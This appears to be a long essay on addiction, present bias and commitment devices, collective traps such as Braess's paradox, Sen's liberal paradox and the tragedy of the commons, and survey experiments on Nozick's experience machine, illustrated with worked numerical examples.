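### Willing and unwilling addicts

Frankfurt's willing and unwilling addicts have the same physical addiction and both take the drug, but only the willing addict endorses the craving. If the craving began to fade, the willing addict would try to restore it and the unwilling addict would be relieved. A brain scan that measured the strength of the craving would therefore not show which kind of addict someone was.

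Frankfurt's distinction between willing and unwilling addicts is hard to apply to Portenoy's patient. She seemed to be an unwilling addict when she begged others to limit her access to the stimulator, but when she demanded it back, she had either come to endorse the craving or failed to resist it. Frankfurt's test can be applied on each occasion, but it provides no way to decide which result should count if they differ.

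Some theorists, including the psychologist Gene Heyman, regard addiction as a form of choice, because addicts respond to prices, threats and rewards. Robinson and Berridge agree that addicts are not as helpless as a man carried off by a strong wind, but they argue for a "motivational compulsion" that distorts choice rather than overriding it. They compare the addict to a starving person, who can refuse food once or several times but is unlikely to refuse it every time.

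Someone can be capable of refusing each time and still be very likely to fail eventually. Suppose a former smoker has a 99 per cent chance of resisting each urge to smoke, independent of the others. Her chance of getting through 200 urges without a cigarette is 0.99 to the power of 200, or about 13 per cent. An observer who saw her face just one of those urges would probably conclude that she had her smoking under control.

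### Rational addiction

In *A Theory of Rational Addiction* (1988), the economists Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy argued that even a heavy addict may be carrying out a consistent plan. In their model, past use of a drug builds up a stock, which shrinks if the person abstains. A larger stock makes life worse overall, for example through ill health or tolerance, but it also makes the next dose worth more, which is what makes the drug addictive.

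Suppose a non-smoker's day is worth 10 without cigarettes and 11 with them, while an established smoker's day is worth 5 without cigarettes and 9 with them. These invented numbers illustrate the model's two features. The smoker gains more than the non-smoker from smoking today (4 rather than 1), but is worse off than the non-smoker whatever either of them does.

A rational person foresees all this. If she cares about her future, she will not start smoking, because one day at 11 leads to many at 9 instead of 10. She might start if she cares little about the future, or if something such as a divorce makes her ordinary days much worse. Once she has the habit, she may quit abruptly if circumstances change, because a strong addiction makes moderate smoking hard to sustain.

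The model predicts, to many people's surprise, that addicts who think ahead will cut down today when they expect higher prices later. Becker, Michael Grossman and Murphy (1994) found evidence for this in American cigarette sales. They estimated that a permanent price rise of 10 per cent cut smoking by 4 per cent in the short run and by 7.5 per cent in the long run. If the theory is right, the government has good reason to tax smoking for the harm it does to others, but no reason to protect informed smokers from themselves, because they have already considered the damage to their own lungs and decided that cigarettes are worth it.

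In *Is Addiction "Rational"?* (2001), Jonathan Gruber and Botond Köszegi accepted part of this. They found that when American states passed tax rises, smokers cut down before the rises took effect, so smokers do think ahead. But people who think ahead can still break their plans, and Gruber and Köszegi pointed out that smokers often underestimate how hard it will be to quit and look for ways to control themselves. They kept most of Becker and Murphy's model and added present bias.

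### Present bias

Present bias means giving extra weight to what happens now. In the standard formula, which the economist David Laibson made popular in 1997, a person values a course of action today as

*U* = *u*₀ + *β*(*δu*₁ + *δ*²*u*₂ + *δ*³*u*₃ + …)

Here *u*₀ is how good today will be, *u*₁ is how good tomorrow will be, and so on. The factor *δ* represents ordinary impatience, which reduces the weight of each further day by the same proportion. The factor *β* applies to every day except today. If *β* is 1, there is no present bias, but if it is less than 1, the whole future loses weight compared with the present.

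Suppose *β* is a half and *δ* is 1, so every future outcome counts half as much as a present one. On Friday night a man can take a drug that will give him 6 units of pleasure right away and cause him 10 units of harm on Saturday.

- **On Thursday**, both the pleasure and the cost are in the future, so both count half. The score is ½ × 6 − ½ × 10 = −2, and he decides not to take it.
- **On Friday**, the pleasure is in the present and counts in full, while the cost still counts half. The score is 6 − ½ × 10 = +1, and he takes it.

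He has learned nothing new between Thursday and Friday, and ordinary impatience could not produce this reversal. If *β* were 1 and *δ* were a half, the score would be ½ × 6 − ¼ × 10 = +0.5 on Thursday and 6 − ½ × 10 = +1 on Friday, so he would, perhaps foolishly, plan to take the drug and then take it.

If the man understands his own weakness, he will want a commitment device. On Thursday he expects to take the drug on Friday, which he scores at −2, so he would give up anything worth less than 2 that day to put the drug out of reach. He might hand his bank card to his sister. A rational addict in Becker and Murphy's sense would give up nothing for this, because he expects to carry out on Friday whatever he plans on Thursday. A man who has the bias but doesn't know it would also give up nothing, because he expects to resist.

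Present bias also explains precisely how a better tool can make its user worse off. In the table, the cost stays at 10 and only the strength of the pleasure varies. In the last column, both days have full weight.

| Pleasure on Friday | Score on Thursday | Score on Friday | What he does | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −3 | −1 | Abstains | 0 |
| 6 | −2 | +1 | Takes it | −4 |
| 8 | −1 | +3 | Takes it | −2 |
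| 12 | +1 | +7 | Takes it | +2 |

When the pleasure is worth 4, he resists it and loses nothing. When a stronger drug raises the pleasure to 6, he takes it and loses 4 overall. The drug leaves him better off only when the pleasure outweighs the full harm of 10. A technology can do the same damage by making a pleasure quicker to get or by delaying its harm.

The example assumes he fully enjoys the pleasure. If Robinson and Berridge are right about some addicts, the craving might count for 6 in his decision on Friday but give him only 1 of enjoyment, and he would lose 9. Present bias and excess wanting are different mistakes, but a commitment device could protect him against either.

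People do use such devices, though not in large numbers. In an experiment in the Philippines, Xavier Giné, Dean Karlan and Jonathan Zinman (2010) offered smokers a savings account and told them they would forfeit the money in it if they failed a nicotine test six months later. Only 11 per cent accepted, but smokers who received the offer were 3 percentage points more likely to pass the test than those who did not, and the difference remained in surprise tests after a year. The low take-up could mean that most smokers were content to smoke, that they overestimated their willpower, or that they disliked the terms. Economists have since found similar self-control problems with phones.

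Gruber and Köszegi argued from their model that the tax on a packet of cigarettes should be at least a dollar higher than harm to other people alone would justify, because smokers with present bias also harm themselves by smoking more than they planned to. Gruber and Sendhil Mullainathan (2005) later found that higher cigarette taxes in the United States and Canada led people who were likely to smoke to report being happier, whereas rational addicts would have reported being less happy.

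A liberal can ask why the man's preference on Thursday should overrule his preference on Friday, as with the gambler who breaks at midnight the resolution he made at noon. The usual answer is that he would agree with his Thursday preference on every day except Friday, including Saturday, when he is living with the consequences. That is a good reason to let him bind himself, but a weaker reason to tax all smokers, because some have no such conflict.

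This complicates the exit argument, because freedom to change one's mind lets people abandon good plans as well as correct mistakes. The sister who holds her brother's bank card helps him only if she refuses when he asks for it back on Friday. Whoever held the stimulator for Portenoy's patient got the same request many times and gave in.

### How many people become dependent, and how many stop

Laboratory cases and models describe how self-control can fail, but not how often it does. In two 2011 papers, Catalina Lopez-Quintero and colleagues used a national survey of American adults to estimate how many users of four drugs became dependent over their lives, and how many dependent people later recovered. Dependence here is a clinical diagnosis based on signs such as tolerance, withdrawal and failed attempts to cut down. People who recovered no longer had the disorder, though some still used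 the drug.

| Drug | Users who ever became dependent | Dependent people who ever recovered | Time for half to recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nicotine | 67.5% | 83.7% | 26 years |
| Alcohol | 22.7% | 90.6% | 14 years |
| Cocaine | 20.9% | 99.2% | 5 years |
| Cannabis | 8.9% | 97.2% | 6 years |

The nicotine figure is high partly because the survey counted people as smokers only after about 100 cigarettes, which excluded many who had tried smoking and stopped. An earlier American survey, which James Anthony, Lynn Warner and Ronald Kessler reported in 1994, found that 32 per cent of tobacco users became dependent. The recovery figures are probably too high, because they rely on people's memories and leave out anyone who died of the addiction before the survey.

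Newer figures for other drugs and groups are consistent with this pattern. Robinson and Berridge cite an estimate that 25 to 40 per cent of people who try heroin become addicted, while under 4 per cent of patients who receive opioids for pain develop problematic use. A 2020 review by Janni Leung and colleagues found dependence in 13 per cent of cannabis users, and estimated the risk at 33 per cent for young people who used it weekly or daily. In the American government's 2021 survey on drug use, about seven in ten adults who thought they had ever had a drink or drug problem said they had recovered or were recovering.

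In *Addiction: A Disorder of Choice* (2009), Heyman used such evidence to argue that most addicts quit, usually without treatment and for ordinary reasons such as money, work and family. He explained their earlier behaviour by how they framed their choices. A smoker whose day is worth 9 with cigarettes and 5 without will always smoke if she considers one day at a time. If she compares years of smoking at 9 a day with years as a non-smoker at 10 a day, she may decide that the bad days in between are worth getting through. On this account, she can quit without any change in her brain if something makes her take the longer view.

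The best-known natural experiment, which *Stigma and Self-Stigma in Addiction* discusses alongside Rat Park, involved American soldiers who used heroin in Vietnam. Lee Robins followed these men after they came home in the early 1970s. Of those who had been addicted in Vietnam, about 5 per cent were addicted again within ten months, and 12 per cent relapsed within three years. The men had left behind the war, the cheap heroin and the friends they used it with, so the study cannot show which of these changes mattered most. But it is strong evidence against the idea that anyone who becomes addicted to heroin stays addicted.

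Robinson and Berridge reply that many people who quit easily may never have developed the lasting change in the dopamine system that their theory describes. Some brain-imaging studies found that people whose reward circuits reacted more strongly to drug cues were more likely to relapse, so there is evidence of the change besides the failure to quit. Without such evidence, the reply would be circular. Heyman may be right about most addicts, and Robinson and Berridge about a minority.

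The figures support the exit argument. Among people who became dependent on alcohol, cannabis or cocaine, at least nine in ten eventually recovered, and most did so without anyone forcing them. But recovery can come very late. If a million people took up smoking and the survey's rates applied to them, about 675,000 would become dependent, and about 340,000 of these would still be dependent 26 years later, some of them for life. Some would develop lung cancer before they quit.

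Quitting also doesn't show that someone was free all along. A woman who stops drinking at 40 may have wanted to stop since she was 30. Some people who never quit may be willing addicts, who have considered the harms and prefer to carry on. The surveys record who met the criteria for a diagnosis and when, but those criteria only partly reflect whether people endorsed what they were doing.

The rates also vary so much between drugs that they give little guidance about a new one. Cannabis and nicotine are both legal or easy to find in much of the United States, but the share of users who become dependent differs several-fold between them. There is no rate for electrical stimulation, because only a handful of patients have ever had the button, and most of them had little else that made them feel better.

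## 1968 to 1990: how individual success can leave everyone worse off

Addicts can fail by their own standards, by craving what they don't enjoy or breaking their own plans. Between 1968 and 1990, mathematicians, economists and philosophers described harms that can occur even when no one fails in this way. Most of their examples are collective traps, in which each person chooses well but everyone ends up worse off, as the law school deans did.

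### A road that slows everyone down

The German mathematician Dietrich Braess showed in 1968 that a new road can make every driver's journey slower, even if the number of cars stays the same and every driver takes the quickest route. In the best-known version of his paradox, from Easley and Kleinberg's *Modeling Network Traffic Using Game Theory* (2012), 4,000 drivers go from a suburb to a city each morning. The northern route is a narrow road followed by a wide one, and the southern route has them in the opposite order. A wide road always takes 45 minutes, while a narrow road takes one minute for every 100 drivers on it.

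If more than half the drivers go north, the southern route is quicker and some switch to it. The drivers therefore settle at 2,000 on each route, and each trip takes 2,000/100 + 45 = 65 minutes.

Then the council opens a free link from the end of the northern narrow road to the start of the southern one, so short that crossing it takes no time. The first driver to try it spends about 20 minutes on each narrow road and gets to the city in 40 minutes, 25 minutes less than before. Others copy her until all 4,000 drivers are using both narrow roads. Each narrow road now takes 4,000/100 = 40 minutes, so everyone's trip takes 80 minutes, 15 more than before the link opened.

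No driver can save time by going back to either original route. The northern route still begins with the crowded narrow road, so it takes 40 + 45 = 85 minutes, and the southern route takes 45 + 40 = 85. *Braess's Paradox* (Rathour, 2021) models the problem as a game and finds that this is the only stable outcome. A narrow road takes at most 40 minutes, even with every driver on it, and a wide road always takes 45, so using both narrow roads is the quickest choice for each driver, whatever the others do.

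The link is a small empowering technology, since it gives each driver another option and costs nothing. Each driver knows exactly where she is going and how best to get there, as the best-judge argument requires, and none mistakes a proxy for the goal or gives in to a craving. They still end up worse off. Freedom to exit doesn't protect them either, because a driver can return to her old route any morning, but she can't bring back the 65-minute journey alone when it also depended on other people's routes.

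HEGL's *Braess's Paradox as a Routing Problem*, a page from Heidelberg University, points out that extra capacity can't lengthen the best possible average journey. Someone directing the traffic could send 500 drivers over the link, at 45 minutes each, and keep the other 3,500 on the old routes, at 67.5 minutes each. The average would fall slightly, from 65 to 64.7 minutes, but most drivers would take longer than before the link existed. In a footnote to *On a Paradox of Traffic Planning* (translated by Braess, Nagurney and Wakolbinger, 2005), Braess asks whether anyone can be required to accept a long drive to reduce the average. He preferred to judge a traffic pattern by the time its slowest drivers take.

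Braess's own example shows when to expect the paradox. It has the same layout, but all five roads, including the link, slow down as traffic increases. His formulas give these journey times:

| Amount of traffic | Journey without the link | Journey with the link |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (light) | 61 | 52 |
| 6 (medium) | 83 | 92 |
| 20 (heavy) | 160 | 160 |

The link is harmful only in medium traffic. In light traffic it helps, because the narrow roads are nearly empty. In heavy traffic the narrow roads are so slow that nobody wants to use both, so the link stays empty. Tim Roughgarden and Éva Tardos proved that if travel times rise in a straight line with traffic, as they do in both examples, a new road can increase journey times by at most a third.

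The Virtual Center for Supernetworks' *The Braess Paradox* gives two real cases. In Stuttgart, traffic got worse after a new road opened and improved only when the city removed it. In New York, traffic flowed better when the city closed 42nd Street for Earth Day 1990, but this is weak evidence because it was a Sunday and people may have stayed away. Rathour reproduces a better example from Easley and Kleinberg's textbook. In Seoul, journeys got faster after the city replaced a six-lane highway with a park, even though about as many cars were travelling as before.

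### Two readers and one book

Braess's drivers harm one another by crowding the same roads, but the Indian economist Amartya Sen found a conflict that needs only two people and no crowding. *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (Sen, 1970) assumes that a liberal society must at least let you decide some personal matters, such as whether you sleep on your back or your front, even if most of your neighbours feel strongly about them. Sen showed that this minimal liberty can clash with the Pareto principle, which says that if everyone prefers one outcome to another, society should rank it higher.

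Ungureanu (2009), in *Paradoxul libertarian în cadrul informațional nozickian*, retells Sen's example of two people, Prude and Lewd, who have one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel then notorious for its sex scenes. Prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than expose Lewd to it. Lewd would most like Prude to read it, because he thinks it would do Prude good, but would rather read it himself than leave it unread.

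| | Prude's ranking | Lewd's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Best | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it |
| Middle | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
| Worst | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |

Society's ranking then follows in three steps:

- If Lewd isn't reading the book, whether Prude reads it is Prude's own business. He would rather not, so society ranks "nobody reads it" above "Prude reads it".
- If Prude isn't reading the book, whether Lewd reads it is Lewd's own business. He would like to, so society ranks "Lewd reads it" above "nobody reads it".
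- Both of them prefer Prude reading it to Lewd reading it, so by the Pareto principle society ranks "Prude reads it" above "Lewd reads it".

Society therefore ranks Prude reading it above Lewd reading it, Lewd reading it above nobody reading it, and nobody reading it above Prude reading it, so every option ranks below another.

Sen proved that this can happen under any rule that accepts all combinations of preferences, follows unanimous preferences (the Pareto principle), and gives at least two people the final say over one pair of outcomes each. *Rights and Social Choice* (2008) states that in some possible situations, such a rule must violate either someone's rights or the Pareto principle. The theorem doesn't establish how often these situations arise.

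If Prude and Lewd each choose freely, Prude leaves the book alone and Lewd reads it, though both would prefer that Prude read it instead. They resemble the drivers who take 80 minutes, except that the drivers care only about their own journeys, while Prude and Lewd care about each other's reading. Sen was willing to accept that society should ignore such nosy preferences, as a liberal might say, but he pointed out that this means giving up the Pareto principle, which many economists treat as beyond dispute. He thought liberty might depend less on rules for combining preferences than on people learning to respect one another's choices.

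The philosopher Allan Gibbard replied in 1974 that a right is something its owner can give up. Karni, in *Collective Rationality, Unanimity and Liberal Ethics*, calls these rights alienable. Prude has a right not to read the book, but he foresees that if he exercises that right, Lewd will read the book instead, which is the outcome Prude likes least. So he waives his right and reads the book. The circle disappears because Prude has withdrawn one of the claims that produced it.

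Sen objected that such a bargain would be hard to keep. Once Lewd had promised not to read the book, Prude would prefer not to read it either, so someone would have to check that he actually did. Policing what adults read in private would itself restrict their liberty.

Nozick instead treated a right as a boundary that nobody may cross without its owner's consent, and he gave rights no place in a social ranking. If he has the right to live in either New York or Massachusetts and picks Massachusetts, society should not rank outcomes in which he lives in New York. Rights remove some options, and society chooses among the rest. On this view, Prude declines the book and Lewd reads it, which leaves society nothing to rank.

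Nozick's answer removes the contradiction, but both men still get an outcome they like less than another. Sen replied that a social ranking meant to take everything into account must include people's ability to exercise their rights. Ungureanu, who sides partly with Nozick, argues that Sen's framework records only what people prefer, whereas Nozick's rights also depend on what they have consented to and how their situation came about. For example, a slave and his master may both prefer that the master doesn't beat the slave to death, but this shared preference doesn't justify the slavery. Ungureanu adds that Nozick didn't notice how far his own answer departs from Sen's framework.

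Other definitions of freedom do not easily avoid the problem. In the philosopher Philip Pettit's republican view, people are free, roughly, when nobody has arbitrary power over them. *The impossibility of a Paretian republican* argues that this view faces a version of the same paradox. According to the website Mapping Ignorance, the philosopher Hun Chung found that the conflict can remain even when people understand and describe the same events differently.

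### Parfit's self-defeating theories

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the British philosopher Derek Parfit defined this kind of failure precisely. He considered theories that give each person aims and tell them how to act. He calls such a theory "directly collectively self-defeating" if, when everyone successfully follows it, everyone's aims are achieved less well than if nobody had. The word "successfully" excludes cases where people are clumsy or unlucky.

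The prisoner's dilemma is the familiar example of how self-interest can leave everyone worse off. Two suspects in separate cells each get a shorter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does. But if both confess, both serve longer than if both had stayed silent. They would do better if neither could confess, just as the drivers did better without the link.

Parfit also argued that people who care about others can fall into the same trap. In an invented example that follows his pattern, Ana and Ben each have one free afternoon. Ana teaches maths well, but her daughter needs help with French. Ben teaches French well, but his son needs help with maths. Each can either teach their own child badly, which is worth 1 to the child, or teach the other's child well, which is worth 3.

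| | Ben teaches his son | Ben teaches Ana's daughter |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana teaches her daughter** | Daughter 1, son 1 | Daughter 4, son 0 |
| **Ana teaches Ben's son** | Daughter 0, son 4 | Daughter 3, son 3 |

Ana's daughter gets 1 more if Ana teaches her, whatever Ben does, and the same is true of Ben and his son. If each parent does the best they can for their own child, each child gets 1 instead of 3. Neither parent is selfish, since most people think parents should put their own children first.

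According to Parfit, a defender of self-interest can say that the theory only advises individuals, and that each suspect does better by confessing. But a morality is meant for everyone to follow together, so ordinary morality is flawed if the result is worse by its own standard when everyone follows it. He thought we should revise it for such cases, so that Ana and Ben would teach each other's children.

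The claim that autonomy is a safeguard resembles the second theory more than the first. Mill's case for liberty rests on how well people's lives go when everyone has it, so he could not dismiss the 80-minute journey by saying that each driver chose well.

Ana and Ben could easily agree to swap. Agreement is harder in the larger groups that Parfit also considered, such as fishermen who each do best by catching more in an overfished sea. In such groups, one person's effect on any other may be too small to notice. Parfit imagined a thousand torturers who each press a button that imperceptibly increases the pain of all thousand victims. Together, the torturers cause agony. Parfit concluded that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if it harms nobody by itself.

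### Pastures, helmets and top marks

Three other lines of work from this period describe further ways success can be collectively harmful. *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968), by the American ecologist Garrett Hardin, is about herders who share a pasture that anyone may use. Suppose there are ten herders, and each extra cow is worth 1 to its owner but does 2 worth of damage to the grass, a loss that all ten share equally. The owner gains 1 and loses 0.2, so he adds the cow. If all ten add a cow, each gains 1 and loses 2.

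The harm in Hardin's example can outlast the choices that caused it. Braess's drivers would be back to 65 minutes soon after the council closed the link, but an overgrazed pasture may take years to recover, so people who learn only from experience may learn too late to prevent the damage. Hardin's remedies were private ownership or "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon". His main concern was population growth, and he wanted to end people's freedom to have as many children as they chose. Mill had defended one restriction on births for similar reasons.

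In a 1973 essay, the economist Thomas Schelling asked why most professional ice hockey players didn't wear helmets. A player without one could see slightly better and looked tougher, but when nobody wore one, nobody gained an advantage and everyone risked head injuries. One player had told *Newsweek* that he didn't wear a helmet because the others didn't, and that nobody would mind if the league made them all wear one. The National Hockey League required helmets for new players from 1979. Like Mill's nine-hour law for factory workers, the rule carried out the wishes of the people it restricted. Judging by what the players wore, an observer would have concluded that they preferred to play without helmets, though many would have voted to require them.

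Schelling also asked how many people have to change together before they gain by it. In the traffic example, the answer is just over 1,000. If 2,000 drivers agree to give up the link and split evenly between the old routes, their journey time falls from 80 minutes to 75. But the other 2,000, who still use the link, take only 60 minutes, so each member of the agreement would save about 15 minutes by breaking it.

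In *Social Limits to Growth* (1976), the economist Fred Hirsch described positional goods, whose value depends on having more of them than others do. Economic growth can give everyone more food but can't put everyone in the top tenth of the class. Suppose 100 students compete for ten university places and each family pays £1,000 for a tutor. If the tutors are equally good, the same ten students get in and the families have spent £100,000. The students may have learned something useful, but none of them has gained an advantage in the competition.

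Another economist, Robert Frank, predicted in *Choosing the Right Pond* (1985) that people would spend too much on things their neighbours can see and compare, such as houses and cars, and too little on savings or safety at work. Surveys give this some support. In 1998 Sara Solnick and David Hemenway reported that about half the people they asked would rather earn $50,000 while others earned $25,000 than earn $100,000 while others earned $200,000, with prices the same in both cases. Far fewer felt that way about holidays. These questions were hypothetical, but researchers have since looked for collective traps more directly among social media users.

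Class rank is a positional good, so a tool that raises marks can work as promised for every student who buys it and still leave their ranking unchanged. Critics of human enhancement make the same point about competition between parents. Nobody can safely stop using the tool, because a student who gives it up while the others keep it will fall behind.

### Bargaining

The British economist Ronald Coase had already given one reason to expect free people to avoid such losses without a ruler. *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960) points out that preventing harm to one neighbour can harm another. If a café's music keeps a neighbour awake, banning the music would harm the café. Suppose the music is worth £300 a week to the owner and the lost sleep costs the neighbour £500 a week. If the neighbour has a legal right to quiet, the owner won't pay enough to buy it, so there is no music. If the owner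 has the right to play, the neighbour can offer him £400 a week to stop, which leaves both better off. The music stops in both cases because quiet is worth more to the neighbour than music is to the owner, and the law only determines whether the neighbour has to pay for it.

This is a powerful defence of free choice, because the two people have used what only they know about their own losses. It also shows that an externality doesn't by itself justify a ban. But the result depends on the parties knowing who has which rights, being able to find and bargain with one another cheaply, and being able to enforce what they agree. Coase stressed that real bargaining is costly, and he wanted economists to study those costs. The neighbour must also have £400. If she is poor, the music may carry on even though she suffers more from it than the owner would from silence.

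The conditions hold well enough for two neighbours, but they fail for Braess's drivers. The 4,000 drivers form nearly eight million pairs, too many to bargain two at a time. If some drivers pay others to stay off the link, everyone who didn't pay gets a quicker journey too, so each has a reason to let somebody else pay. Some people now hope that AI agents will make bargaining easier by doing it for their users. That would help with the number of deals, but each driver could still leave the payment to others, and people who can't take part in the bargaining, such as future generations, would still have no say.

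A toll would solve the traffic problem more simply. If drivers value their time equally, a toll worth 25 minutes would make the link no better than the old routes. Drivers would return to those routes, the trip would again take 65 minutes, and nobody would pay the toll. Each driver would still choose her own route, but someone would have to impose the toll on everyone, including drivers who object, and know enough about the roads to set it at the right level.

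### Rules that the users write

Hardin assumed that the herders would keep adding cows until an owner or a government stopped them. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the American political scientist Elinor Ostrom collected cases in which the users of a shared resource had limited their own use. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 forbade anyone to send more cows to the summer pasture than he could feed through the winter. The rule was easy to check, and the local official who enforced it had a reason to look for violations because he kept half of each fine.

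In Alanya, on the Turkish coast, about 100 fishers had come close to ruining their fishery by the early 1970s, and they sometimes fought over the best sites. Over the next decade their cooperative worked out a system for sharing them. The cooperative listed the usable sites, spaced so that nets at one didn't block fish from reaching the next. Each September the fishers drew lots for a starting site. From then until January each boat moved one site east every day, and from January to May one site west, so everyone had a turn at the good sites. The system needed hardly any policing, because anyone who took someone else's turn at a good site would soon be caught by the fisher whose turn it was.

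Ostrom found that the arrangements that lasted had much in common. It was clear who could use the resource, the rules suited local conditions, and most users could help to change them. Monitors were users themselves or answered to the users. Penalties started small and grew with repeated offences. Ostrom, James Walker and Roy Gardner later ran laboratory versions of the problem. Groups did much better when they could talk to one another, even though nobody could enforce what they agreed.

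This evidence is a serious challenge to Hardin. His herders are trapped only as long as they can't change the rules, and Ostrom showed that real ones sometimes can. The evidence doesn't show how often they succeed, because she chose arrangements that had lasted to see what they shared. She also described failures, such as the fishery at Bodrum, elsewhere in Turkey, where local fishers competed with trawlers and charter boats and nobody managed to limit the catch. Even her successes involved at most about 15,000 people, who depended heavily on the resource and usually expected to go on living alongside one another. The buyers of a new consumer technology may number in the millions and never meet.

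Whether the fishers of Alanya were exercising individual autonomy depends on the kind of autonomy meant. They had less freedom from interference, since none of them could fish where he liked on a given morning. But a fisher who preferred the lottery to a free-for-all was acting on a desire he endorsed, like the man who gives his sister his bank card on Thursday so that he can't buy drugs on Friday.

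That man, however, binds only himself. A fisher has little reason to accept limits unless the others do too, so one fisher's good judgement could not have saved the fishery. The group had to decide, and it decided well because its members knew such things as which sites were worth having and how far apart to space the nets. Hayek would have recognised this as the kind of local knowledge that planning offices lack. It is a reason to let users write the rules, but not to let each of them ignore the rules.

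A defender of individual choice would be right to call the lottery just a contract with 100 signatures if every user had agreed to it and could leave without great loss. But few groups are unanimous, and the children of Törbel inherited rules that their ancestors had written. A farmer who disliked the limit on cows could have moved away only by giving up his land and his share of the pasture. For people in his position, the rule was a form of collective government, though one in which they had a say.

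Users who make their own rules may also harm people outside the group. Rival bakers, for example, each gain customers by cutting prices, but they all lose profits when they all do it. This collective trap benefits their customers. If the bakers agreed to keep prices high and punished anyone who undercut the rest, they would be governing themselves in much the same way as the fishers, and the town would pay more for bread.

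## 1974 to 2018: would free people choose a pleasure machine?

The drivers on Braess's road and the fishers of Alanya knew what they wanted and had trouble only because their choices affected one another. Nozick's experience machine raises the other worry, that people might want the wrong thing. Philosophers have since tested his thought experiment on students and internet users. Transhumanists, who want to use technology to improve human bodies and minds, have defended less drastic kinds of artificial happiness, and a few writers have asked whether mass wireheading could bring down a civilisation.

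Whether plugging in would be bad for someone and whether people would do it are separate questions, though many discussions conflate them. Many people smoke or put off dental check-ups even though doing so is bad for them. So if most people in a survey say they would refuse the machine, this might show that plugging in is bad for them, that few would do it, or neither.

### Nozick's machine

In the 1974 version, you float in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain and have whatever experiences you chose beforehand, such as writing a great novel or making a friend. Every two years you come out to choose your experiences for the next two. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* quotes the 1989 version, in which you plug in for life and forget that you ever did. Friendly aliens run the machines, so nobody has to stay outside to look after anyone else.

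Nozick expected readers to refuse the machine, and gave three reasons. People want to do things, not just experience doing them. They want to be a certain kind of person, and a body in a tank is neither brave nor kind. And the machine confines them to a world that people have made up, which cuts them off from anything deeper.

Nozick was arguing against any theory on which a life goes well or badly only because of how it feels from the inside. Hedonism is the best known. If such a theory is true, refusing the machine is a mistake. But refusals don't prove the theory false, because most people could be making that mistake. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore prefers the more modest argument that if most people care about reality for its own sake, the best explanation is that reality is worth caring about. Explaining the refusals in some other way would weaken that argument.

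### Looking for another explanation

Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, gave the 1974 version to 79 first-year students of marketing and philosophy, and 66 (84 per cent) chose reality. But about a third of them gave reasons that ignored the set-up, for example that the machine might break down. Guido Löhr (2018) tested several versions and found such mistakes among 46 per cent of the philosophers who chose reality and 39 per cent of the laypeople.

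Another possible explanation is status quo bias, an unreasonable preference for things to stay as they are. To test for it, Felipe De Brigard (2010) reversed the choice, asking people whether they would leave a simulation they were already in. In The Chronicle of Higher Education's retelling, a man tells you that your whole life so far has been a computer program and asks whether you want to be unplugged. De Brigard put this to 72 American students in three groups of 24. In the group told nothing about their real lives, 13 wanted to leave. Three wanted to leave in the group told they were really prisoners in a maximum security jail, and 12 in the group told they were really millionaire artists in Monaco.

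Some accounts report only the prison result, which makes the bias look larger than it was, since anyone might prefer a pleasant illusion to a cell. The other two results are more informative, and they count against both explanations. Nearly everyone would have left if reality mattered to them above all, and nearly everyone would have stayed if they only wanted to keep things as they were. Each group had 24 people, so the true shares could be 20 percentage points higher or lower.

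Leaving might also mean losing everyone you know. Basil Smith (2011) emphasised that loss in a similar survey of a more varied sample from two countries, and 71 per cent of respondents chose to stay in the machine.

In *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, Weijers argued that status quo bias best explains why people refuse the machine, but his later results suggest it is only part of the reason. *Experience Machine Experiments* (Weijers 2018), a set of workshop slides, shows how support for the machine grew as he changed the question. Rewording it to remove distractions added 16 percentage points. Asking about a stranger called Boris instead of the student added 12. Saying that Boris had already spent half his life in the machine, the change aimed directly at status quo bias, added another 12. By then 55 per cent thought Boris should plug in, and Weijers concluded that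 the thought experiment gives no strong evidence for or against hedonism.

In 2011 Weijers told students that people in the machine still made their own decisions, and 60 per cent said Boris should connect. In 2012 he told a different sample that people in it only felt as if they did, and 55 per cent said the same. The gap could be chance, but the loss of real choice does not seem to have troubled many of them.

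Other philosophers have stopped asking people to choose a machine. Shelly Kagan imagined a businessman who is happy because his family loves him and his colleagues respect him, and another who feels exactly the same but is being deceived by his family and colleagues. Most people think the first man's life goes better. But both lives are equally pleasant, so people give up no pleasure by preferring the first, and even someone who is 99 per cent sure that only feelings matter should pick it in case they're wrong. Kagan's example is good evidence that people give reality some weight, but it doesn't show how much pleasure they would give up for it, which is what would matter if the machine went on sale.

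### Would people plug in?

Philosophers who want to know what is good for a person disregard some influences on people's answers. One philosopher in Löhr's study refused the machine because he or she could not ignore "my husband and son", although Nozick had told readers to set such duties aside. Those duties are among the most important facts for predicting what people would do. Status quo bias also matters for prediction because, even if it may be irrational, it would keep many people from trying the machine and many of those who tried it from leaving.

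The exit argument fails for the 1989 machine, because users who don't know they are inside can't decide to leave. Users of the 1974 machine come out every two years, but they would then compare the best experiences they could imagine with waking in a wet tank and finding that their friends had moved on.

Weijers also surveyed American adults online in 2018. When he asked whether it would be best for them to accept a machine for life, 42 per cent of 140 people said yes. He told another 101 people that all their family and friends had already accepted machines, and 68 per cent said yes.

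| Choice | People asked | Preferred the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Enter Nozick's 1974 machine | 79 students | 16% |
| Leave a machine for an unknown real life | 24 students | 46% |
| Leave a machine for a prison cell | 24 students | 88% |
| Leave a machine for wealth in Monaco | 24 students | 50% |
| Connect Boris, who has spent half his life in one | 77 students | 55% |
| Enter a machine for life | 101 to 140 adults | 42%, or 68% if family and friends have |

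Suppose that people did what they said was best for them, and that the share willing to plug in rises in a straight line from 42 to 68 per cent as more of their family and friends do so. At first, 42 per cent plug in. Those still outside have then lost 42 per cent of the people they know, so more of them follow, and the total rises to 53 per cent, then 56, and settles at about 57. Around 15 people in every 100 would have plugged in only because others did, and some of them would probably have preferred that nobody could, which makes this a collective trap. The people who chose to stay in reality would also have lost more than half their friends to the machine.

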